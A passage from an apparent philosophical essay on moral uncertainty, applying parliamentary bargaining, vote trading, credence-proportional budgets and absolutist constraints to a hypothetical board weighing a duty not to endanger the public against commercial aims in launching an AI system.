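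s^p × (1 − (1 − w)s)^(1 − p).

The same method as before gives

p/s = (1 − p)(1 − w)/(1 − (1 − w)s),

which simplifies to s = p/(1 − w), or 1 if that figure is greater than 1.

This is the top of the range. The commercial delegate's utility is 1 − p, the same as it would expect from the lottery with no deal, so the non-endangerment delegate takes the whole gain from trade. The exception is when w is greater than 1 − p and s has reached its maximum of 1. For example, with w at 0.9 and p at 0.2, full safety lowers the commercial delegate's utility by only 0.1, to 0.9, compared with 0.8 from the lottery.

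Proposition 3 in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt explains why the split is so uneven. When the efficient options lie on a straight line, we can extend the line in each direction until one view is down to its disagreement utility. Each view's gain is then its credence times the most it could gain anywhere on the extended line. With w at 0.6, the line reaches a commercial utility of zero at s = 2.5, and the non-endangerment delegate gets a fifth of that, or 0.5. A safety level of 2.5 is impossible, but the formula uses it because the commercial delegate's disagreement point includes losing every low-stakes issue. A bloc with 20 votes out of 100 could hardly inflict that loss, so this disagreement point seems generous to the non-endangerment delegate, and other disagreement points give it less.

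The formula gives the same safety level for the ordinary delegate described above, as long as v is greater than 1 − w, because that delegate's gain is v × s instead of s, which is only a change of scale. The delegates' different priorities produce the concession, and a delegate can have those priorities without ranking safety above everything else.

One worry is that this lets a view with a tiny credence determine a decision. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive the condition under which the Nash solution is the low-credence view's favourite option. In the running case, the condition reduces to p > 1 − w. If 99% of the commercial delegate's value depends on the low-stakes issues (w = 0.99), a credence in non-endangerment (p) of just over 1% secures full safety. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave readers to decide whether such results are objectionably fanatical. This one seems acceptable, because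 the commercial delegate gives up only 1% of its total value for full safety.

### When the votes have no buyer

All of this depends on the fiction that a lottery decides. If the two delegates know that the majority simply wins, the commercial delegate already controls every low-stakes issue with its 80 votes. Another 20 would add nothing, so their value falls from pw to zero. The commercial delegate takes the low-stakes issues without giving anything in return and sets s to 0. A contributor to the *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* thread described the same effect, noting that every ballot is valuable when a vote is nearly tied, but all of them become worthless as soon as one changes hands.

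Newberry and Ord stipulate the lottery to keep a majority from dictating every outcome. But showing that delegates who expect a lottery would trade will not persuade someone who thinks a view with 80% of the credence should win on every issue.

A minority can trade its votes under ordinary majority rule when no other bloc has a majority. Suppose the board splits its 0.8 credence in commercial obligations into 0.45 for investors and 0.35 for customers, and the delegates for these two groups disagree about prices. Any two of the three delegates now form a majority. The Shapley–Shubik index, a standard measure of voting power, is the share of all possible joining orders in which a delegate turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Here the second delegate to join always does this, and each delegate is second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a third of the voting power, including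 the one with only 20% of the credence.

For example, suppose that pricing is the only low-stakes issue, that it carries 60% of the value for both commercial delegates, and that both want an immediate launch. If nobody trades and the non-endangerment delegate abstains on pricing, the investors win that vote 45 to 35 and the launch goes ahead with s = 0. Now suppose the non-endangerment delegate gives its 20 pricing votes to the customers' delegate in exchange for the customers' 35 votes on safety. Together they win both votes 55 to 45. Safety rises from 0 to 1, the customers' utility rises from 0.4 to 0.6, and the investors' utility falls from 1 to 0.

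The investors would try to break up this alliance. They could offer the customers low prices and no safety measures, which would be worth 1 to the customers and 0.4 to themselves. The non-endangerment delegate could then offer the investors high prices with a safety level of 0.5, which would be worth 0.8 to the investors. This could go on indefinitely, since every agreement has an alternative that some majority prefers. Koehler proved in *Vote Trading and the Voting Paradox* (1975) that the preferences that make vote trading possible are the same as those that produce cycles in majority voting. So a pivotal minority can do very well, but it can rely on its gains only if nobody can back out of a trade.

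Timing raises the same problem, even with two delegates. If the company settles its prices in January and its launch plan in June, the non-endangerment delegate has to deliver its side of the bargain five months before the other delegate does. One contributor to the *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* thread observed that trading more or less breaks down when votes happen in sequence and nobody can enforce a contract. A theorist can stipulate that imaginary delegates keep their promises, but a real board would have to remember in June to give the non-endangerment view extra weight in return for January's concession.

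### Two lexical delegates

The low-stakes votes also lose their bargaining value if the commercial delegate is lexical and puts the earliest and widest possible launch first. It would then refuse any increase in s, even to win every other issue, just as the non-endangerment delegate refuses any decrease. This is equivalent to setting w to 0, so the formula gives s = p, the same result as when safety is the only issue on the agenda. Both delegates could still do better if the company found a launch plan that delivered most of the safety with little loss to the launch, like the one in the previous section that gave 70% of the safety for 30% of the loss. But the compromise would have to be within the launch plan, since neither delegate will accept concessions on other issues in exchange.

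A lexical commercial delegate might have a different first priority. Suppose it cares above all that the company honours its existing contracts. Suppose also that a vote on those contracts is on the agenda and that delaying the launch would not breach any of them. Without a deal, the non-endangerment delegate's 20 ballots create a one-in-five chance that the company breaks its contracts. The commercial delegate would agree to any level of safety to remove that risk. This is equivalent to setting w at 1, and the non-endangerment delegate gets a safety level of 1. Two uncompromising delegates can therefore both secure their first priorities if those priorities do not conflict.

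### What happens when people trade votes

The idea that trading lets people win where they care most is much older than the moral parliament. *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes* (Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey, 2012) describes a long-standing conjecture among economists and political scientists that votes could be traded like other goods, so that people who care more about a decision could gain more influence over it and compensate the rest. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock claimed in 1962 that trading votes across issues must lead to better outcomes because it lets voters express how strongly they feel.

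Riker and Brams replied in *The Paradox of Vote Trading* (1973) that a trade benefits the people who make it but can harm everyone else. If everybody trades, everybody can end up worse off. Suppose three voters make three trades, one between each pair. In each trade, both traders gain 1 and the third voter loses 3, because the third voter was on the winning side of both issues until the other two swapped votes. Each voter is in two trades and left out of one, so each gains 2, loses 3, and ends up 1 worse off. A later article, *The Paradox of Vote Trading: Effects of Decision Rules and Voting Strategies on Externalities*, extended the paradox to committees that require unanimity.

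The paradox arises only when a trade harms a delegate outside it. A parliament with two delegates has no such delegate, so a deal that both correctly judge to be an improvement is an improvement for the whole parliament. The objection is much stronger with three delegates. In the example above, the investors' delegate had the most credence and lost everything when the other two traded.

Riker and Brams also suspected that one trade would lead to another without end unless the rules restricted trading. Casella and Palfrey (2018), in *Trading Votes for Votes. A Dynamic Theory*, showed that trading can always come to a stop. In their model, an odd number of voters decide several yes-or-no proposals by majority rule, and they can exchange votes as if they were physical ballots. An allocation of votes is stable if no group can trade votes among its members to reach a result they all prefer. From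 any starting point, some sequence of trades leads to a stable allocation, and if every available trade has some chance of happening next, the voters are certain to reach one eventually. Roughly, this is because traders usually give up votes on issues they value less for votes on issues they value more, and there is a limit to how far this can go.

The stable result is efficient if voters can form groups of any size, including the whole committee, but it may not be if they can trade only in pairs. Riker and Brams's paradox can then occur.

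The model's stability depends on traders being unable to take their votes back. In the three-delegate example, the non-endangerment delegate ends up with 55 votes on safety and the customers' delegate with 55 on pricing. The investors' delegate can't undo either result with its remaining votes, and neither of the others wants to sell. If the delegates had exchanged only promises, the investors' delegate could have started the cycle of rival offers.

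Trading can also end with the same outcome it started with. In one example in Casella and Palfrey's theory paper, five voters would pass two proposals if nobody traded. Two voters who dislike this result swap votes and defeat both proposals, which raises their payoffs from −1 to 0 and lowers another voter's from 3 to 0. Then two others swap votes, and both proposals pass again.

Real people's trades often have this lack of effect. In *Trading Votes for Votes*, Casella and Palfrey (2017) put 85 Columbia University students into committees of five, which decided two issues in one version of the experiment and three in the other two versions. Each student could see how much every member stood to win on each issue. Everyone started with one vote per issue and could offer to swap a vote on one for a vote on another. Trading stayed open for two or three minutes, with extra time after each trade,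 and then a computer cast each student's votes for the outcomes that student preferred.

Almost every group traded, usually two or three times in a round. By the end of the round, 76% of the vote allocations were stable in the two-issue version and 64% in each of the three-issue versions. But both traders gained immediately, as the theory predicts, in only 17% to 26% of trades, depending on the version. If the students had traded at random, the figure would have been 3% or less. More than 40% of trades made no immediate difference to either trader's payoff. In every version, the most common final result was the one the committee would have reached without trading.

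The students were also bad at predicting what others would do next. In the three-issue versions, both traders ended the round better off after about 4% to 6% of trades and worse off after about 12% to 14%. With two issues, the figures were 5% and 3%, so the extra complexity may have contributed.

These results are evidence against the hope that trading will reliably move influence to where people care most. They are weaker evidence about the moral parliament, because the committees used majority rule, under which a vote matters only if it tips the result. The students often moved votes to issues they valued more even when this didn't change the result. Under proportional chances voting, each of those votes would have improved their odds. The non-endangerment delegate also has a much easier problem than the students did, because it has one trading partner and wants only one thing. A board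 trying to work out what a parliament of many views would agree to faces a problem more like the students'.

A minority can concentrate its influence without trading. Under storable votes, a scheme that Casella proposed in 2005, voters can move their own votes from one issue to another within a fixed budget. The non-endangerment delegate could do this without anyone else's agreement.

Putting all its votes on safety does not help the non-endangerment delegate much. Suppose the parliament has five issues, safety and four low-stakes ones, and each of the 100 members has five votes. The non-endangerment delegate has 100 of the 500 votes and puts them all on safety. The commercial delegate has the other 400. Because a lexical delegate is completely predictable, the commercial delegate knows it can win each low-stakes issue with one vote and put its other 396 on safety. Under majority rule the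 safety level is then 0. Under proportional chances voting the expected safety level is 100/496, or about 0.2, which is what the non-endangerment delegate would have had if votes could not be moved between issues, so it has given up the low-stakes issues and received nothing in return. To get a safety level of 0.5, it has to offer to withdraw from those issues as part of a deal, and the commercial delegate has to believe that it would otherwise contest them.

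## The case for giving each delegate a share equal to its credence

Some philosophers propose dividing an agent's resources between moral views in proportion to credence. The delegate for each view can then spend its share as it likes or trade it. With 20 votes out of 100, the non-endangerment delegate can lose every vote, but under this proposal it controls a fifth of the company's budget even if it never reaches a deal.

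### Dividing the resources

Plant (2022) calls the idea internal bargaining in *Wheeling and dealing*. He imagines the agent as a group of sub-agents, each certain of one moral view and each owning a share of the agent's money and time proportional to the agent's credence in that view. In one of his examples, a donor has 60% credence in a view that prioritizes preventing human extinction and 40% in a view that prioritizes people in poverty today. Money spent on one cause makes no difference to the other, and neither sub-agent can offer the other a better deal than spending its own share separately, so the donor splits the money 60–40. Plant avoids fanaticism because a view with a tiny credence gets a tiny budget, however much is at stake according to that view.

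Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, develop the idea into what they call Moral Marketplace Theory. They start with Jane, who is giving away her fortune and is torn between deworming pills for distant children and soup kitchens nearby. Their intuition is that she should divide the money according to her credences, and they point out that large philanthropic funders already do something similar. They say the intuition is attractive in this case because the two charities neither help nor hinder each other and both views regard the decision as high-stakes.

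Lloyd argues by analogy with economics in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*. People want more than is available, and societies often deal with this by giving each person some property and letting them trade. If the starting shares are fair and the traders are well informed and rational, each trade leaves both sides better off. Moral views also compete for limited resources, so Lloyd gives each view a share equal to its credence and lets it trade.

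Giving each delegate a share equal to its credence changes the disagreement point, which is the outcome if the talks fail. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt choose theirs based on whether the resulting model gives sensible advice. Kaczmarek and colleagues use the outcome in which each delegate spends its own share as its view recommends. They apply the Nash formula with equal exponents, so credence affects the bargain only through the size of the shares.

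### Trades and contracts

Delegates have a reason to trade when their spending would cancel out. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a donor with equal credence in a view that wants more people to be born and a view that wants fewer. She can give to a fertility charity, a contraception charity or a malaria charity. On each view, giving all the money to its favourite charity is worth 10, to the charity it opposes −10, and to the malaria charity 3. If each delegate spends its half on its favourite, both end up with 0. Both do better if they sign a contract that sends all the money to the malaria charity.

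A deal is easy to reach in this example because the credences are equal. Plant notes that a delegate with £1,000 may prefer to pursue its own project and let a delegate with £1 slightly counteract it. Suppose the split in the fertility case is 80–20. Without a deal, the larger delegate gets 8 − 2 = 6, so it will not agree to give all the money to malaria, which would give it only 3. But a partial deal still helps both. Under the Nash formula, about 56% of the money goes to fertility and 44% to malaria, which raises the larger delegate's value to about 6.9 and the smaller one's from −6 to about −4.3. The smaller delegate gets this concession because it would otherwise spend its money undoing the larger one's work.

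Lloyd uses a different bargaining rule, Position Maximin, which suits a lexical delegate such as the non-endangerment delegate better because it needs only the delegate's ranking of the deals, not a utility function. The rule considers only efficient deals that no delegate likes less than the disagreement point. For each of these deals, it calculates what fraction of the others each delegate likes no better. It then picks the deal whose lowest fraction is highest.

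In the running case, with w at 0.6, the possible deals give the commercial delegate every low-stakes issue and set s between 0.2 and 0.5. Position Maximin selects the midpoint, 0.35, because it is better for each delegate than half of the other deals. The Nash formula gives the same answer if we use s as the non-endangerment delegate's utility and the lottery as the disagreement point. Position Maximin has its own weakness, since the midpoint depends on how we measure the options. Lloyd assumes that some scales are privileged, for example that hours measure time better than the logarithm of hours does, but safety may have no privileged scale.

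Delegates can also make contracts about future decisions. In one of Lloyd's examples, an agent with equal credence in two views has 100 units of money to spend now and another 100 later. One view's favoured option is available only now, and the other's only later. If each delegate spends half the money each time, each gets a value of 750. If they instead spend everything on the first option now and everything on the second later, each gets 1,100.

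The previous section raised the worry that a board might concede on prices in January and forget in June what it owed in return. Under Lloyd's theory, the board in June should do what the delegates would have agreed to if it had always had its current credences and evidence. If the board's credence in non-endangerment has fallen from 0.2 to 0.1, the non-endangerment delegate gets only what a credence of 0.1 would have secured, even though it gave up its influence over prices when the credence was 0.2. Lloyd accepts this because he thinks an agent should not be bound by credences it no longer has.

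### The Moral Parliament Tool

The research organisation Rethink Priorities has built a web tool that lets users try this approach on charitable giving. The user fills a parliament with delegates for different worldviews and chooses among 19 hypothetical projects. Each worldview has scores for how much weight it gives to things like animals, future people and avoiding risk. The tool combines these scores with facts about each project to calculate how highly each worldview rates it. Under the Moral Marketplace setting, each delegate allocates its share of the budget and the tool adds up the allocations. The Nash bargaining setting starts from the same shares but lets the delegates make deals.

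The two settings gave very similar results when Rethink Priorities modelled the effective altruism community using a survey of its members' moral views. According to Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods*, a supplement to the tool, the settings differ only when the delegates can reach a bargain, which is somewhat rare. Each of the main worldviews strongly favours helping a group that matters much less to the others, such as animals or future generations. As a rule of thumb, delegates will compromise on a project only if each thinks it is at least half as good as its own favourite.

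To see where the half comes from, suppose two delegates have $100 each and neither values the other's favourite project. If they pool their money, the compromise project gets $200 instead of each favourite getting $100. A delegate gains only if a dollar spent on the compromise is worth more than half as much to it as a dollar spent on its favourite. If the delegates can contribute unequal amounts, the condition is that their ratings of the compromise add up to more than 1, where each delegate rates its own favourite 1.

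The company might well have a project that serves both delegates. Suppose it has $1 billion to spend, so the non-endangerment delegate controls $200 million and the commercial delegate $800 million. Software that monitors the company's AI systems might reduce danger 70% as much per dollar as the best containment measures, and might also help sales 70% as much per dollar as the best commercial project. If each delegate puts in $200 million, each gets as much as it would from $280 million spent on its own favourite project. A lexical delegate can agree to this because it gains safety and gives up none.

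The tool cannot model bargains over time. It also gives every project a single number for each worldview, so a user cannot enter a lexical ranking directly. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that people who think in terms of duties might rank options differently than the tool assumes and behave differently in a parliament.

### A fifth of the company's budget

If the delegates make no deal, the non-endangerment delegate spends its whole $200 million on safety research and containment. An ordinary delegate might stop when the next dollar would do more good elsewhere, but a lexical delegate with an insatiable duty keeps spending as long as another dollar would reduce the danger. If its duty is satiable, it spends any leftover money on its second-tier preferences.

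Giving the delegate a fifth of the budget may not produce a safety level (s) of 0.2, because s depends on the price of what the delegate wants as well as on its credence. Suppose containment makes up a third of the delegate's demand, and the rest concerns delay and access. If $200 million pays for all the containment it wants, s is about 0.33, which is a disproportionate concession. If full containment would cost $1 billion, s is only about 0.07.

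The commercial delegate may also respond by cutting its own safety spending. If it would have spent $50 million on containment to protect the company's reputation, it can now leave that to the other delegate. The company's total safety spending then rises by $150 million instead of $200 million.

A bigger difficulty than either of these is that one delegate's spending here does exactly what the other delegate most wants to prevent. A duty not to endanger the public requires the company not to do something, and the commercial delegate can pay for a dangerous launch out of its own $800 million. The intuition about Jane relied on the two charities not interfering with each other.

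In the fertility example, each view thwarts the other. Containment, by contrast, makes a launch safer without stopping it, so the commercial delegate has little reason to pay the other side to stop funding it. It would have a reason to pay if the non-endangerment delegate planned to spend its money on delaying the launch, perhaps by campaigning for stricter regulation. Under Moral Marketplace Theory, that plan counts as the no-deal outcome only if the non-endangerment delegate thinks it is the best use of its money. Rethink Priorities leaves open whether a model should let delegates extort concessions from each other.

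### Paying the commercial delegate not to launch

Lloyd recognises that some conflicts are about behaviour and not about how to divide resources. For example, if someone wants to share embarrassing facts about you, you can pay them to sign a nondisclosure agreement, and they will accept if they value the money more than the gossip. Similarly, the non-endangerment delegate could give the commercial delegate resources in exchange for delaying the launch.

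Suppose each month of delay costs the commercial delegate $25 million. The non-endangerment delegate can then buy at most eight months, and only if it spends nothing on containment. If the launch is worth $2 billion, the non-endangerment delegate cannot afford to prevent it. The commercial delegate could also use the payment to build the next system sooner, so a delegate that cares only about reducing danger might decide that research is a better use of the money.

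Who has to pay whom depends on who holds the right at the start. In Lloyd's example, you have to pay for silence because he supposes that the law doesn't classify the gossip as defamation. If it did, you might not have to pay. Similarly, if the non-endangerment delegate began with a right to veto dangerous launches, the commercial delegate would have to buy its permission, and a lexical delegate would not sell at any price. The starting assignment therefore determines whether the company launches. We can use credences of 0.2 and 0.8 to divide a budget, but not to decide who starts with this right.

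### Choices that cannot be divided

A launch may also be an all-or-nothing decision. Kaczmarek and colleagues admit that dividing resources in proportion to credence gives no guidance in such cases, and sometimes gives terrible guidance when applied literally. They imagine 10 giraffes trapped in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another as the water rises. Blocking one shaft with bricks saves all the animals in it and drowns those in the other. Blocking neither saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. The agent has equal credence in a view that counts all the animals equally and one that counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe. Giving each view half the bricks would partly block both shafts and kill every animal, which both views consider the worst outcome.

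Their solution, which Lloyd also uses, is a random dictator lottery in which the delegates can make contracts before the draw. In the mineshaft case, tossing a coin to decide which shaft to block has an expected value of 15 on the equal-status view and 7.5 on the other. Blocking neither is worth 16 on the first view and 8 on the second, so the delegates agree to block neither, whoever wins the draw.

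Sometimes the delegates have nothing to agree on. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider someone with 10% credence that they should push a man called George in front of a trolley to save two strangers, and 90% credence that this would violate his rights. One delegate wants the chance of a push to be as high as possible and the other wants it to be as low as possible. They describe two versions of their theory for such cases. In one, the agent holds a lottery and pushes George with a probability of 10%. One co-author finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". In the other version, the agent does whatever the lottery would be most likely to select, which in this case is not pushing George.

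George is safe because the view that forbids pushing him has 90% of the credence. If we swap the credences, the agent is certain to push him under the most-likely-option version. The non-endangerment delegate also has a minority share, so if safety is the only issue, it has a one-in-five chance of stopping the launch under the lottery version and no chance under the most-likely-option version.

Trading can improve the delegate's chances if the board settles the launch and the low-stakes issues together. Kaczmarek and colleagues think an agent should choose among all the plans it can decide on now, and a board can easily decide on prices and a launch at the same meeting. With w at 0.6, the halfway deal described above would raise the chance of no launch from 20% to 35%. The board would still launch if it chose the most likely option. The halfway deal would raise the chance of no launch above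 50% only if w were greater than 0.75. If the board can instead choose an intermediate plan with s = 0.35, the delegates can agree on that plan and the board doesn't have to round to the most likely option.

Plant is more hopeful about indivisible choices because he expects delegates to bargain over time. He imagines someone with 40% credence that eating factory-farmed meat is seriously wrong and 60% that it is permissible. Serving 40% of the usual meat and 60% of the usual salad would be a poor compromise, and he dislikes a lottery because it ignores how much each delegate cares about the choice. He suggests that the person eat the salad and that the permissive delegate get something in return later, such as extra charity work. The permissive delegate, which has the larger share, could insist on the meat, but then the other delegate might not cooperate when the permissive one wanted its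 resources.

This works because the larger sub-agent hardly minds eating salad. But the commercial delegate may strongly object to postponing a launch. A threat to withhold a fifth of future budgets would worry it only if it expected to benefit from that money, but the non-endangerment delegate was going to spend the money on safety anyway.

### Why should credence set the share?

One objection to all of these proposals is that they assume a division of the money when they ought to derive it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a formula to calculate the division from credences, while their critics start with the division. Being 20% confident in a view doesn't obviously entitle it to 20% of the money, and a theory of moral uncertainty should presumably explain why it does.

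A defender can reply that every bargaining model has to give credence some role at the start. Giving a view with 20% of the credence 20% of the resources is at least as natural as giving it an exponent of 0.2. Lloyd adds that his disagreement point follows from the idea of fair starting shares, so he doesn't have to choose one by looking at the results.

Lloyd also argues against using the Nash solution to set the shares. Suppose a donor has 60% credence in a view that favours global health and 40% in one that favours future generations. The global-health delegate is risk-averse and would be as happy with 36% of the money for certain as with a 60% chance of all of it. If a random dictator is the disagreement point, the Nash solution gives global health only half the money, because its delegate is so keen to avoid the lottery. Lloyd sees no reason why a view should lose a sixth of its share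 because of its attitude to risk. A non-endangerment delegate is likely to be cautious about risk too, so it would benefit from a guaranteed share.

The intuition behind proportional shares may be less reliable than it feels. Lloyd cites evidence that people often divide their savings equally among the funds on offer, so they put four-fifths into bonds when offered four bond funds and one stock fund. That looks like a mistake, and splitting donations between moral views could be a similar one. Lloyd replies that his intuition about moral uncertainty survives reflection far better than any intuition he has about splitting investments.

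Even if he is right about donations, the intuition is hard to apply to a launch. A fifth of the budget, a one-in-five chance of a veto and a fifth of the full delay are all shares equal to a credence of 0.2. They have very different effects on safety, and the board can't use the case for proportional shares to decide which of them the non-endangerment delegate should get.

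## The case for treating non-endangerment as a constraint outside the bargain

Every proposal so far makes the non-endangerment delegate give up either votes or money in exchange for safety. People with an absolutist view of the duty not to endanger the public, who think no amount of good could justify violating it, will object to this however much safety it produces. They think the company should first rule out every option that endangers the public, then let the delegates bargain over the rest.

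### A duty with a price

When the two delegates trade votes, with w at 0.6, the non-endangerment delegate votes for a launch plan that meets at most half of its demand, because it doesn't have enough votes to get a better one. An absolutist thinks this misdescribes the duty, because if a company may not put people in danger for profit, that ban still holds when the objectors run out of votes.

In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach illustrates this way of thinking with a society that could secure its future happiness by torturing one innocent child. Some people will ask how many would benefit and how much torture it would take. Others find these questions repugnant because they think no answer could make the torture permissible. Lee-Stronach explains their reaction by proposing that the value of doing good depends on how one does it. If you torture a child to make others happy, your generosity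 has little or no moral value to weigh against the wrong. He finds a similar idea in Kant, who held that a good will is the condition of every other good.

Lee-Stronach (2018) points out in *Morality Under Risk* that putting safety ahead of profit can mean several things. If safety merely outweighs profit, the duty is a very strong preference, and the parliament already has a delegate for it. Safety might instead cancel profit, so that money the company makes by endangering people counts for nothing. Or it might exclude profit, so that the board should decide without considering it, whatever it is worth. A board that accepts cancellation or exclusion has a reason to settle safety before the bargaining starts, because otherwise the commercial delegate would be bargaining for gains that should not count.

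### Almost every act carries some risk

The main objection comes from Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. They ask how a ban on intentionally killing innocent people applies when nobody knows whether an act would break it. In their example, a skier is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people, and nobody knows whether the skier intends to kill them. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier.

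If the ban covers any chance of killing an innocent person, it forbids the shot, along with driving and almost everything else people do. If it covers only acts the agent is certain will kill an innocent person, it almost never applies. The absolutist therefore seems to need a threshold probability above which the ban applies.

Acts that each stay within a limit can exceed it together, as with the two product releases earlier. Suppose you may shoot a skier if the chance that the skier is innocent is below 10%. Two skiers on separate slopes each threaten ten people, and each has an 8% chance of being innocent. You may shoot either one, but shooting both carries about a 15% chance of killing at least one innocent person, which is over the limit. Similarly, if a company releases an update every week and each has a 0.08% risk of disaster, the risk over a year is about 4%.

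A fixed limit also fails when every option exceeds it. Suppose the company finds a fault in a system that hospitals rely on. Withdrawing the system carries a 0.3% risk of disaster, and repairing it while it runs carries a 2% risk. A limit of 0.1% forbids both and gives the company no reason to prefer the safer one.

Lee-Stronach proves that both problems threaten any rule that allows some risks, forbids others, and judges each act without comparing it to the alternatives. The result holds whether the rule limits the probability of harm, the expected harm, or another measure of risk. A company that screens options one at a time before they reach the parliament uses such a rule.

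### Lee-Stronach's reply

Lee-Stronach thinks absolutists can avoid these problems by comparing options. Under a lexical ranking of expected scores, with safety first, the company should withdraw the faulty hospital system.

His thesis applies this rule to an official deciding whether to raise the speed limit for self-driving cars. A higher limit would please passengers but might kill pedestrians, and she gives safety lexical priority over pleasure. In one version, there is a 5% chance that pedestrians will be careless. If they are, the safety score is −1,000 with the higher limit and −2 with the current one. Both options carry some risk, but the rule still gives her a clear answer. The expected scores are −50 and −0.1, so she keeps the current limit.

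A harder version supposes that a higher limit would make pedestrians more careful. The chance of carelessness is then 0.1% with the higher limit and 45% with the current one, and the expected scores are −1 and −0.9. The official must keep the current limit because its score is 0.1 higher, however many passengers would benefit from changing it. Lee-Stronach replies that she should ignore possibilities that are improbable enough. His example cut-off is odds of 1 to 99 relative to the most probable alternative. She then ignores the 0.1% chance, so the higher limit scores 0 and she raises it.

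He does not think odds of 1 to 99 are right for every decision. The official should use whichever cut-off would produce the most expected safety if she followed it as a policy. Checking every far-fetched possibility takes time and can lead to worse decisions.

This reply works better for a speed limit than for the launch of a frontier AI system. With a cut-off of 1 to 99, the company would ignore any disaster with a probability below 1%, which may include most of the disasters that the non-endangerment delegate worries about. Lee-Stronach could argue that the stakes justify a much lower cut-off, but then a tiny chance of disaster would again override any commercial benefit. He concedes that the problem could return for agents who can reason well about very small probabilities, and a company with a team of risk analysts is presumably better at this than one busy official.

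Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, objects that ignoring improbable possibilities makes a decision depend on how one divides them up. Suppose a company ignores any possibility with a probability below 1%, and a launch could cause a disaster in three ways, each with a probability of 0.8%. The company ignores all three if it lists them separately, but has to take the danger into account if it lists them as one possibility with a probability of 2.4%.

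Lee-Stronach answers problems like this by letting the moral view itself determine how to divide the possibilities. If the view is concerned with fairness to particular groups, the official should consider the risk to each group. If the danger threatens everyone equally, as a nuclear disaster might, she may only need the total probability. A duty not to endanger the public seems to require the total, so the company should use 2.4%. This works for a single launch, but it doesn't settle whether the company should add up the risks of 52 weekly updates.

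His thesis also develops a less strict version of moral priority. In it, saving a life is worth 10, and the value of curing headaches rises with the number of cures but never reaches 10. Saving a life for certain therefore beats any number of cures. But a 1% chance of saving a life is worth only 0.1, so it loses to a batch of cures worth 5.

Similarly, we could put a ceiling on the value of the company's commercial benefits. The highest risk that any commercial benefit could justify is then the ceiling divided by the badness of a disaster. If the ceiling is a thousandth as large as the badness of the disaster, that risk is 0.1%. Unlike a bare limit, this has a rationale, but it also lets the company trade the duty against profit, since a larger profit justifies a larger risk until the ceiling is reached. The company would also still have to decide whether last year's profits count towards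 this year's ceiling. Lee-Stronach raises the same question about a donor who has already paid for thousands of headache cures and then receives another $1,000 to give away.

Neither version gives the absolutist a workable screen. If the company admits only the options with the highest expected safety, s is 1 and the commercial delegate can vote only on prices and markets. The non-endangerment delegate would choose the same safety level if it ran the company alone. If the company uses a ceiling instead, the non-endangerment delegate has an ordinary utility function and can bargain like any other. Only a fixed limit keeps the duty outside the bargain while leaving the commercial delegate some say over safety, but Smith and Jackson's objection undermines such a limit.

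### Bargaining over a limit

The board could also keep the limit but let the delegates bargain over whether to meet it. Suppose again that the non-endangerment delegate sees no value in partial progress, so its utility is 1 once the safety level reaches a limit, s₀, and 0 below it. It doesn't contest the low-stakes issues, so the commercial delegate wins them all. The delegates then only have to settle the probability, q, that the company meets the limit. If the company does not meet it, s is 0. The commercial delegate's expected utility is 1 − (1 − w)s₀q. With the worst case over all options as the disagreement point, the Nash solution maximises

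q^p × (1 − (1 − w)s₀q)^(1 − p),

which gives

q = p/((1 − w)s₀),

or 1 if that figure is greater than 1.

With p at 0.2 and w at 0.5, the company is certain to meet a limit of s₀ = 0.4. If s₀ is 1, it meets the limit with 40% probability. The expected safety level is 0.4 in both cases, which is also what a delegate that valued every increase in safety would get. In general, the bargain guarantees any limit up to p/(1 − w), so putting the duty outside the bargain matters only for higher limits.

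An absolutist will reject the 40% lottery, even though the formula counts a 40% chance of doing one's duty as 40% as good as doing it. If the company may not launch without precautions, it presumably may not draw lots to decide whether to take them. Suppose the duty limits the risk of disaster to 0.1%, a launch with precautions has a risk of 0.05%, and a launch without them has a risk of 1%. Before the draw, the lottery carries a risk of 0.4 × 0.05% + 0.6 × 1% = 0.62%. This is more than six times the limit, so the duty forbids the lottery too.

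A delegate that judges lotteries in this way can't have the utility function above, or any other. It prefers the safe launch to the unsafe one. Mixing each of them half and half with the unsafe launch gives a lottery with a risk of about 0.5% and an unsafe launch for certain. Both are over the limit, so a delegate that regards everything over the limit as equally forbidden is indifferent between them. But the axioms require it to keep its original preference. The lexical delegate's ranking, by contrast, violated only continuity.

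### Vetoes and credence

A limit outside the bargain gives the non-endangerment view a veto, and a default of not launching would have much the same effect. The veto is equally strong whether the board's credence in the view is 0.9, 0.2 or 0.01. An absolutist might defend the veto by arguing that profits from a dangerous launch count for nothing, so the commercial delegate has no legitimate complaint. But that claim is part of the non-endangerment view, so a board that relies on it has taken sides on the question it is unsure about.

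If the board gives one absolute duty a veto, it needs a reason not to give one to others. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, discusses the principle that a rational person has some credence in every claim that isn't a logical falsehood, including the claim that torturing babies for fun is always obligatory. If every absolute duty had a veto, that duty would forbid doing anything else. Tarsney notes that when an agent weighs reasons by credence, such a claim can be too improbable to be worth considering.

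The board could require a minimum credence for a veto, say 0.15. The non-endangerment delegate would then lose its control over safety if the board's credence in its view fell from 0.15 to 0.14. The result would also depend on how finely the board divides the views, as it does under My Favourite Theory.

An absolutist might say that even a 20% chance that a launch is gravely wrong is reason enough not to launch, just as I would not demolish a building if there were a 20% chance that someone was inside. This is a good argument, but it depends on how bad the wrong would be compared with the benefits, so it supports maximizing expected choiceworthiness more than a veto.

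Two vetoes can also leave the company with no permitted option. Suppose the commercial delegate regards contracts as absolutely binding, and the company has promised to deliver a system by June, but the safety tests can't finish before September. The commercial delegate vetoes any delay, and the other delegate vetoes a launch in June.

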